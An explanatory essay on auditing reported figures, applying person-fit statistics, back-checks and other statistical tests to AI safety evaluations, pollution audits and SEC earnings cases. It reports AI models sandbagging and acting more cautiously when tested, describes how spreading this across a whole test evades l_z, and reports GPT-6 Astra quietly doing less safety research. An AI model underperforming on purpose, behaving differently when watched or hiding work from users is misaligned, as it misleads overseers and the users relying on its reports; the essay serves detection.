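Suppose a test has five questions, all with a discrimination of 1, and a rule applies to any AI model that passes at least four. Models A and B both pass three. Because the discriminations are equal, the estimate of ability depends only on the number of passes, so both models get the same estimate and the same predicted chance of passing any given question.

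| Question | Chance of passing | Model A | Adds to l | Model B | Adds to l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | pass | −0.11 | fail | −2.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | pass | −0.22 | fail | −1.61 |
| 3 | 0.6 | pass | −0.51 | pass | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.4 | fail | −0.51 | pass | −0.92 |
| 5 | 0.3 | fail | −0.36 | pass | −1.20 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3 passes | −1.71 | 3 passes | −6.54 |

The expected value and variance are the same for both models:

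E(l) = −0.33 − 0.50 − 0.67 − 0.67 − 0.61 = −2.78

Var(l) = 0.43 + 0.31 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.97

The standard deviation is therefore 0.99. Model A's l_z is (−1.71 + 2.78) / 0.99 ≈ 1.1, so its pattern is a little more orderly than average. Model B's l_z is (−6.54 + 2.78) / 0.99 ≈ −3.8.

Chen, Liu and Liu (2026) explain in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* that l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution for long tests, and that a common rule is to flag anyone below −1.645. Five questions are too few for that approximation, but the auditor can calculate the probability exactly. Among honest test-takers who pass exactly three of these five questions, only about one in 280 would pass the three hardest.

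The normal distribution also assumes that the auditor knows the test-taker's true ability. In practice the auditor estimates it from the same answers, which makes l_z vary less than it should, so the usual limit gives too few alarms. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simpler form of it. The auditor replaces Var(l) with

Var(l) − [Σ Pⱼ′ ln(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ))]² / I

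where Pⱼ′ is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability, and I is a measure of how much information the test gives about ability. In the example this lowers the variance from 0.97 to 0.91 and moves Model B's result from −3.8 to −3.9. The free R package *PerFit* calculates many person-fit statistics.

### Person-fit on AI safety tests

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied l_z to language models to find out whether an auditor could recognise a model that behaves more safely during a test than in ordinary use. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test on which a model passes a question by refusing. A high score is therefore favourable, and a "difficult" question is a request that few models refuse.

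They first calculated l_z for 171 genuine models and set the limit at −0.87, the value that flags the lowest 10%. An auditor using this limit would needlessly re-examine about 17 of those models. The 10% limit from a standard normal table, −1.28, would have flagged fewer genuine models but probably missed more of the non-genuine ones.

The researchers then had models act more cautiously, either throughout the test or on only one category of harm. Under plain instructions, l_z flagged 10 of 11 runs when the change was limited to one category, but only 2 of 11 when it covered the whole test. Across all three wordings of the instructions, it flagged 90% of the one-category runs and 35% of the whole-test runs.

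These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 11 runs goes from about 59% to almost 100%. Two out of 11 is hardly better than chance, since a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag at least two of 11 genuine models about 30% of the time.

A change across the whole test is hard to detect because the auditor estimates ability from the same answers. If a model becomes more cautious on every request, its estimated ability rises, and its answers look like those of a model that is always that cautious. The same is true of deliberate failures across the whole test. Suppose a model could pass all five questions in the example but answers as a weaker model would. It fails questions 4 and 5 first, which gives it Model A's ordinary pattern. If it failed questions in only one subject, it would miss easy questions there and still pass hard ones elsewhere, which would lower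 l_z.

"Evenly" here means in line with each question's difficulty. A model that failed every question with the same probability, regardless of difficulty, would be easier to detect.

To catch changes that affect the whole test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's estimated ability with its own earlier estimate, using 40 questions. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, including all those under plain instructions that l_z had missed. Together, the two checks detected at least 94% of runs of every kind. Their combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10%, the rate for l_z alone, and the comparison works only if the model behaved normally the first time.

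All these models were instructed to behave this way, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to do so might be harder to catch. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that a small model told to underperform on a multiple-choice test favoured certain answer positions, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly over the options. An auditor can shuffle the options and see whether the preference stays with the position or follows the content. But a more capable model could produce both a plausible score and a normal spread of answers.

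### Why the published total isn't enough

In the five-question example, ten patterns of right and wrong answers give a total of three, and the total alone can't show which one occurred. The auditor needs a log of every question, answer and score, like those Inspect writes, along with the exact model version, its settings and any instructions that came with the questions.

Developers and researchers often don't publish these records. Ho and colleagues had to compare models by their average scores because many benchmarks had no results for individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every test run produces these results, but that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the total. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

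One model's log isn't enough either, because the auditor needs answers from many other models to estimate how difficult the questions are. Even 192 models are few by the standards of human testing, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical assumptions to get stable estimates. If a company writes its own secret test of dangerous capabilities and gives it only to its own models, an outside auditor may have nothing to compare the answers with. The company could provide its older models' results, but these may share the same problem. In simulations that Chen, Liu and Liu cite, the power of the corrected l_z fell from 96% to 76% as the share of test-takers who weren't really trying rose from 10% to 30%, because their answers distorted the difficulty estimates.

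The auditor should then read the questions that contributed most to a low l_z. Some may have wrong answer keys. Others may have leaked into the model's training data, which can make a hard question easy for that model alone. Even if no one has interfered, a model that specialises in chemistry may answer hard chemistry questions correctly and fail easy biology ones.

### A developer's choice or the model's own behaviour

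Even after ruling out these causes, the auditor can't tell from l_z who was responsible. The answers, and therefore l_z, could be identical whether the developer instructed or trained the model to answer differently during tests or the model did so without anyone at the company intending it. In the second case, the company may have honestly reported a misleading score.

Investigating the second possibility takes much more evidence, as a recent example shows. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less work on safety research without telling the user, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI had built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the graded items in the safety version and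 16% in the capabilities version.

When OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, and considered excessive caution the most likely explanation. Tests of earlier versions showed that the gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

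An auditor with only the test answers could not have done any of this. To tell a developer's choice from a model's own behaviour, the auditor also needs the instructions used in the test, the training records, saved earlier versions of the model and staff messages about the results. If those records show that someone added an instruction for the test and removed it before release, that is evidence of a developer's choice. If they show no such step, the model's own behaviour becomes a more likely explanation, but the record of that step could also be missing.

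## Spot checks that measure again what was reported

The most direct way to check a reported value is to measure the same thing again. A back-check does this for a sample of records. The auditor picks the sample at random so that the company can't prepare the right files in advance, and the second measurement comes from someone the company neither chooses nor pays. The supervised retests in Chicago's schools were back-checks of this kind.

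The back-checker can rerun an AI evaluation on the same model. An incident can't be repeated, so the back-checker has to rescore it from server records and customer complaints, without seeing the original score.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each check misses with probability 1 − p. When 5% of the records are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of at least one hit. When 1% are false, it takes 299. The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 59 checks do almost as well in a log of four million records as in one of 4,000.

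If all 59 records are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the log is false. In a log of 4,000 records, up to about 200 could still be false.

The invented incident log seems to contain only about 30 moved incidents, or 0.75% of the total. A random sample of all 4,000 would need about 380 incidents for a 95% chance of including even one of them. But the bunching shows where to look, because those 30 should be among the 110 incidents from 6.80 to 6.99. If the auditor draws ten of the 110 at random, the chance of at least one hit is

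1 − (80/110 × 79/109 × … × 71/101) ≈ 0.96

Rescoring an incident properly might take a day, so this is the difference between two weeks of work and more than a year.

One hit proves only that at least one score was wrong. To estimate how many are wrong, the auditor needs a larger sample. Suppose the auditor rescores 40 of the 110 incidents and 11 come out at 7.0 or more. That suggests about 30 false scores in the whole group, with a 95% range of roughly 18 to 42. The bunching estimator gave a range of about the same width, but it relied on a guess about how honest scores would be distributed, which the back-check doesn't need.

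If 30 of the 110 scores were false, the auditor should find about 11 of them in a sample of 40. If none of the 40 came out at 7.0 or more, the likelier explanations would be that staff really did make incidents less severe, or that the distribution naturally has a hump just below 7.0.

Even careful scorers disagree. If two scorers typically differ by 0.1, some incidents that were honestly scored 6.9 will get 7.0 when rescored. The auditor should therefore also rescore some incidents from just above the cut-off. Honest disagreement moves scores in both directions, so it can't easily explain why 11 of 40 incidents from below the cut-off would move above it while only one of 40 from above would move below.

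The formula assumes that the back-checker recognises every false record they check, which is optimistic when the evidence is months old. If the surviving records expose only half of the false scores, the chance of catching at least one by checking ten incidents falls from 96% to a little under 80%.

Only part of the sample should come from just below the cut-off. Some should come from the rest of the log, because a company that scores every incident 0.3 points too low has false values throughout it. Some should also come from an outside list, such as customer complaints, because there may be incidents that staff never entered in the log.

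### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on back-checks comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private audit firm, which measured their emissions three times a year and reported them to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors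 were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced the visits.
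- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and independent readings under both systems.

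The clearest case is particles in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. This difference would be hard to explain if the cluster in the auditors' readings had an innocent cause. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the back-checks should have shown the same cluster.

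The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit by default, because that was cheaper than measuring. A reported value just below a cut-off can therefore be false even when the true value is well below it.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up. The gap between 39% and 14% in the table suggests that some false reporting continued.

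Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

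This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, nobody can say how much the back-checks alone achieved. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any single part would have worked well by itself. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision could simply keep the money, and one who faced back-checks but still depended on the plant for next year's contract would have a reason to stay lenient. Two observations give hints about the separate parts. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start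 of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors under the old rules seem to have become more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither observation comes from the random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### Checks that people can see coming

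Auditors in Gujarat arranged their ordinary visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters properly on the day and switched them off afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then have reported a misleading figure. The United States has had a similar problem on a national scale.

Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitors take a sample only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference was greatest in periods of high pollution, when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

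Between 2001 and 2013, the air was on average only 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on other days, according to a press summary in Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). Where a station closed for good, pollution on its former monitoring days rose to the level of the other days, which is strong evidence that the schedule caused the gap.

An auditor can estimate such a gap with a regression of the form

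yᵢₜ = αᵢ + β uₜ + γ wᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the pollution at site i on day t, αᵢ is the site's usual level, and wᵢₜ is the weather and season. The variable uₜ is 1 on unmonitored days and 0 on monitored days, so β is how much higher pollution is on unmonitored days. The values of y have to come from a source that runs every day and that the polluter doesn't control. The official monitor can't provide them because it has no readings for unmonitored days.

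A six-day cycle suits the method because the monitor runs exactly once on each day of the week in every 42 days, so weekend traffic can't produce the gap. As a placebo test, the auditor can drop the real monitoring days and pretend that the monitor ran a day or two later. The estimate of β should then be close to zero.

The same comparison works for AI services. Suppose a regulator inspects a chatbot's outputs every sixth day, and an independent complaints service counts reports of harmful answers every day. Over 144 days, the count averages 94 on the 24 inspection days and 100 on the other 120, with a standard deviation of 12. The gap of 6 has a standard error of

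12 × √(1/24 + 1/120) ≈ 2.7

so it is more than twice its standard error, provided that the days are roughly independent. The auditor would next ask whether the company had used stricter filters on inspection days.

Switching the monitor off is another way to avoid a bad reading. American states run many of the monitors themselves, and the rules typically let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled samples in any three months. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether shutdowns coincided with the pollution alerts that local governments issue based on their own forecasts. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

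The EPA's inspector general reported in September 2025 that soot levels rose by about 4% when certain daily monitors went offline, and by 9% at sites that sample every third day, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). These averages are weaker evidence of intent than the timing of the alerts, because a wildfire or heatwave could raise pollution and also disable equipment.

American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this test from signals such as steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

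Repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed the false result, however independent the laboratory was. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A back-check therefore has to differ from the original test in any feature that could reveal that a test is under way. Its timing should also be random, so that every day or record has the same chance of selection regardless of what happened the day before. The regulator can safely publish that chance, as in Gujarat, as long as it keeps the dates secret.

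### Repeating benchmarks and recalculating compute

AI developers' figures are easiest to check on public benchmarks, because anyone with access to the model can run the test. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with results from its independent runs. The comparison covered eight models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI, for example, reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The reported score for Mistral's model was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's, though it came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed.

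None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but each comparison alone is weak evidence against inflation because Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. A test with a standard error of 2.7 points would miss a 3-point inflation about four times out of five. The eight comparisons together are more informative, with reported scores averaging 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's and a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. Widespread inflation by 5 points is therefore very unlikely, but inflation by 1 or 2 points is still possible.

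The result is also weak evidence about tests with a legal cut-off. Developers want high scores on GPQA, and a false score is easy to catch once the model is public. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer may want a low score, the questions may be secret, and the model may not yet be public. Only an auditor with special access could repeat that test.

No auditor will repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, so they have to recalculate its compute from hardware records. Suppose a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 10,000 processors, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the processors performed 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the reported total should have taken about 27.5 days. If the data centre billed the developer for all 10,000 processors for 35 days, the same formula gives 1.2 × 10^25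 FLOP.

The developer now has to account for seven and a half days. The processors may have sat idle because of hardware failures, or they may have run failed experiments, which the EU guidelines exclude. The auditor can check the first explanation against the processors' activity counters and the electricity meter, and the second against the job list.

Bills alone can sometimes show whether a model is below the cut-off. A processor can't exceed its peak speed, so 10,000 of these processors need at least 11.6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had them for only ten days and used no other hardware, the model is below the cut-off at any utilisation.

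When an auditor samples jobs from the excluded work, giving larger jobs a higher chance of selection makes a large mislabelled job easier to catch. Suppose the developer has labelled 2,000 jobs as exploratory research, but one of them, which used 10% of that category's compute, was really part of the main training run. A simple random sample of 29 jobs would include it about 1.5% of the time. If the chance of selection on each draw is proportional to a job's compute, 29 draws will include it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. Financial auditors use the same method to find large errors in a company's accounts.

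### METR's work inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR had an unusual opportunity to compare an AI company's public statements with its internal data. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what they could use includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews; thezvi quotes the list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

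One statement METR examined was Anthropic's claim, in its public risk report in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR also read. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

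METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The finding matters because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

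Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

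An understatement like this one falls short of manipulation. On the indicator that METR used, "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true. For a related measure, the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell from such data whether the real figure was above or below 2. METR also got the less flattering estimate from Anthropic itself, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

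However, the public wording put an uncertain estimate on the less worrying side of a round number, and outside readers could not see how close it was to that number. This resembles measurement discretion more than false reporting. An auditor would think worse of it if earlier drafts showed that staff had calculated several indicators and picked one because it fell below two, or had changed a 2.1 to a 1.9. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic did either.

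A back-checker can also mistake a difference in data for an understatement. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, while METR estimated it at 1.9. According to Infobae, METR's figure differs because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR meets only part of the definition of an independent back-checker. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models, as NDTV reports. But Anthropic invited METR and could redact any non-public information. The terms were even stricter for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could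 have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
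| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A confirmation that a model used less than 10^26 operations would mean different things at different levels. At level 1, the auditor might have checked the developer's arithmetic using the developer's own inputs. Recalculating the total from bills and processor records needs the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for higher levels. Even then, the auditor may not be able to rule out that the developer rented more hardware elsewhere.

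Several of their recommendations address the problem that ruined the old system in Gujarat. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Engineering colleges did part of that job in Gujarat, where their back-checks tested the auditors as well as the plants. Illinois will require large developers to commission their own yearly audits from 2028. Unless the state adds something like random assignment or back-checks, those auditors will have some of the same incentives that auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

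### When the model recognises the test

Some language models can detect from a request's wording or format that it is probably part of a test, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory testing. If a model responds more cautiously when it detects a likely test, the company's and the auditor's results will agree but misrepresent ordinary use, and a comparison like Epoch AI's can't reveal the error.

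An auditor can treat the problem as another comparison of monitored and unmonitored periods. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 400 harmful requests in the standard test. The auditor draws 400 similar requests at random from the log of real conversations and finds that the model refused 91% of them. The gap of 7 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.98 × 0.02/400 + 0.91 × 0.09/400) ≈ 1.6 points

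so chance is a poor explanation. But the real requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful. To check this, the auditor can take requests from the log, rewrite them in the style of the test and give them to the same version of the model. If it now refuses 98% of them, the test format probably caused the gap. If it still refuses about 91%, the requests themselves were probably different.

Artificial conversations that imitate ordinary use can replace the log, but they are less reliable because the model may recognise them as tests too. If the model behaves the same way in the standard test and the imitation, it may be consistent, or it may have recognised both as tests. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the auditor can count how often that reasoning mentions a possible test. This gives only a rough lower limit on how often the model suspects a test, since it can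 do so without writing it down.

Records of real use avoid most of this difficulty, because they show what the model did before anyone selected the conversation for a check. But they contain private information about users, so the auditor may have to work on the company's premises or have software remove personal details first. The auditor should draw the sample personally and keep the selection secret until the company has handed over the complete log.

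## From a statistical warning to a finding

Rescoring incidents by hand or recalculating compute from bills takes weeks, so a regulator can't do it for every company. It will usually run quick statistical tests on all of them and investigate only the ones they flag, many of which may be honest.

Suppose a regulator tests 200 series of reported values, such as the incident logs of 200 services, and 10 of the series contain manipulated values. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 60% power, it flags on average 6 of the 10 manipulated series and 9.5 of the 190 honest ones. The regulator could lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, but this might reduce the power to 40%.

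| Alarm level | Power | Manipulated series flagged | Honest series flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6 | 9.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 40% | 4 | 1.9 | 68% |

At the 5% level, then, most of the warnings are false, although every one of them is statistically significant. The stricter level gives more trustworthy warnings but misses six of the ten manipulated series instead of four. In general,

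share of warnings that are right = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

where α is the false-alarm rate and π is the base rate, the share of all series that are manipulated. Regulators rarely know π. If only 2 of the 200 series were manipulated, only about one warning in nine would be right at the 5% level.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the alarm level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But a test with 60% power at the 5% level would have only about 7% power at this stricter level, so the regulator would on average find fewer than one of the ten manipulated series.

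Holm's method is a slightly less strict version. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m for m tests, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Kwon applied it to four differences in the comparison of AI code reviewers described earlier. Grouping the runs by case had already raised the smallest p-value to 0.0625, and Holm's method multiplied it by four, to 0.25. Without the grouping and Holm's method, Kwon could have reported two significant results from the same data.

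For deciding whom to investigate, it often makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the warnings. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where k is its rank and q is the share of false warnings the regulator will accept. Everything up to that rank gets a warning. With 200 tests and q = 20%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0034 and 0.0060. The first four are under their limits, while the fifth and all the later ones are over. The regulator would therefore investigate four companies and expect no more than about one in five such investigations to be a waste of time. Bonferroni's correction would have left only the first.

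The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also for many kinds of positively related tests.

### Adding up separate signs

A second sign can greatly strengthen a weak warning, and the effect is easiest to calculate with odds. In the first example, the odds that a series is manipulated start at 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A warning at the 5% level is 12 times as likely for a manipulated series as for an unmanipulated one (60% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 12 to 19, the 39% in the table.

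Suppose the auditor also finds many unexplained late edits, which appear in half of all manipulated logs and in 5% of honest ones. If honest companies with bunching are no more likely than other honest companies to have such edits, the odds of manipulation rise tenfold again, to 120 to 19, or a probability of about 86%.

The auditor can't do this with a caliper test and a density test on the same log. Both depend on the same few dozen incidents near 7.0, so a chance surplus that triggers one will often trigger the other. Suppose that, among logs that have failed the caliper test, the density test gives a warning for 80% of honest ones and 95% of manipulated ones. Its warning then multiplies the odds of manipulation by only 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2, which raises the probability from 39% to 43%. Before counting a second sign as new evidence, the auditor should ask how often an honest company with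 the first sign would also have the second.

### The missing fours

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has used a pattern of this kind in earnings per share to choose whom to investigate. Companies calculate earnings per share to a fraction of a cent but report them in whole cents, so 22.4 cents is rounded to 22 and 22.5 to 23. A manager with 22.4 cents therefore needs to find only another tenth of a cent per share to report a full cent more.

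If managers do this often, too few unrounded results should have a 4 in the first decimal place. Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko began looking for this shortage in 2007. According to The Stanford Daily, the first version of their study covered the filings of 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006 and found significantly too few fours. The published version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), which they wrote with Yao Shen, reports that the shortage is especially strong when rounding up lets a company meet analysts' forecasts.

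The study's online appendix contains two checks on the cause. First, when a company has a loss, rounding down is favourable and the pattern reverses, with the digits 1 to 4 too common and 5 to 9 too rare. A general dislike of the number four would not explain this reversal. Second, the missing fours are associated with changes in short-term accounting estimates, such as money owed but not yet paid, and show no significant link to real changes such as cuts in research spending. This makes sense, because a company discovers the 4 only after the quarter has ended, when it is too late to change what it did. The cause is therefore more likely to be measurement discretion or false reporting than real avoidance.

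A lack of 4s is weak evidence against a single company. An honest company has about a one in ten chance of reporting a 4 each quarter, so it has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of reporting none in ten quarters. The appendix compares companies with and without such a run, leaving out each year's final quarter. Companies with no 4 in ten quarters reported one in 7.9% of later quarters, compared with 9.0% for the others. Over the following forty quarters, that would be 3.2 fours instead of 3.6.

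A longer run without a four is stronger evidence, but only if nobody went looking for it. According to AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number*, the computer maker Dell reported no fours between 1988 and 2006. An honest company would have roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing that over about 70 quarters. But if all 22,460 companies had reported honestly for that long, about 14 would have matched Dell's record by luck. Few companies last so long, so the real number would be much smaller. Dell later restated several years of results, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had misled investors by using hidden reserves to smooth its quarterly results.

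*Quadrophobia* found that companies with missing fours were more likely to face SEC enforcement actions and investor lawsuits, and to correct their accounts later. The link to later corrections is the least secure because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all their other predictors, though adding the last one also shrank the sample. According to the working paper's abstract, a company could produce the pattern through proper accounting.

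### What turned the pattern into cases

*Better to Round Up Than Down* (BloombergQuint, June 2018) reported that the SEC had asked at least 10 companies about adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share. AlixPartners adds that SEC economists had repeated parts of the missing-fours study and found similar results. These inquiries became known as the EPS Initiative. In a September 2020 press release, the SEC announced the first two cases, against the carpet maker Interface and the bank Fulton Financial.

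By the time it issued its order *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), the SEC had much more than a statistical pattern. Analysts expected Interface to earn 31 cents per share for the third quarter of 2015. In October, the first internal draft came out 2 cents short. The company's controller told staff to make adjustments to achieve "a pick up of about 740k", and later that day they cut the expense for a stock grant by $628,000. The next draft was still just short. The controller and the chief financial officer then had staff reverse the $225,000 set aside for a consultant's bonus. This added 0.2 cents per share, just enough for earnings to round up to 31 cents.

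The company still owed the consultant the bonus and began setting money aside for it again after closing the quarter's books. The SEC said correct accounts would have shown about 27 cents. In a later quarter, the controller asked for a higher recorded value for an insurance policy, with the words "Think we are gonna need that cash surrender value".

The messages give the required amount first and the accounting reason later or not at all, and the drafts show what the figure was before each change. A distribution of digits could not have shown any of this. *SEC Dings Two Firms on Internal Controls* (Radical Compliance, 2020) quotes the SEC's finding that Interface's staff often recorded manual adjustments with "nothing more than an email or oral directive". The missing paperwork was itself a violation, which the SEC could establish without deciding what anyone had intended.

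Other cases rested on different records:

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC compared |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | $5 million | Successive drafts, late manual entries and the instructions behind them |
| Fulton Financial | $1.5 million | A reserve in the accounts with the valuation method in the same filings |
| Healthcare Services Group | $6 million | The date when losses from lawsuits became probable with the date when the company recorded them |
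| Gentex | $4 million | A cut in the amount set aside for bonuses with the analysis the rules required |

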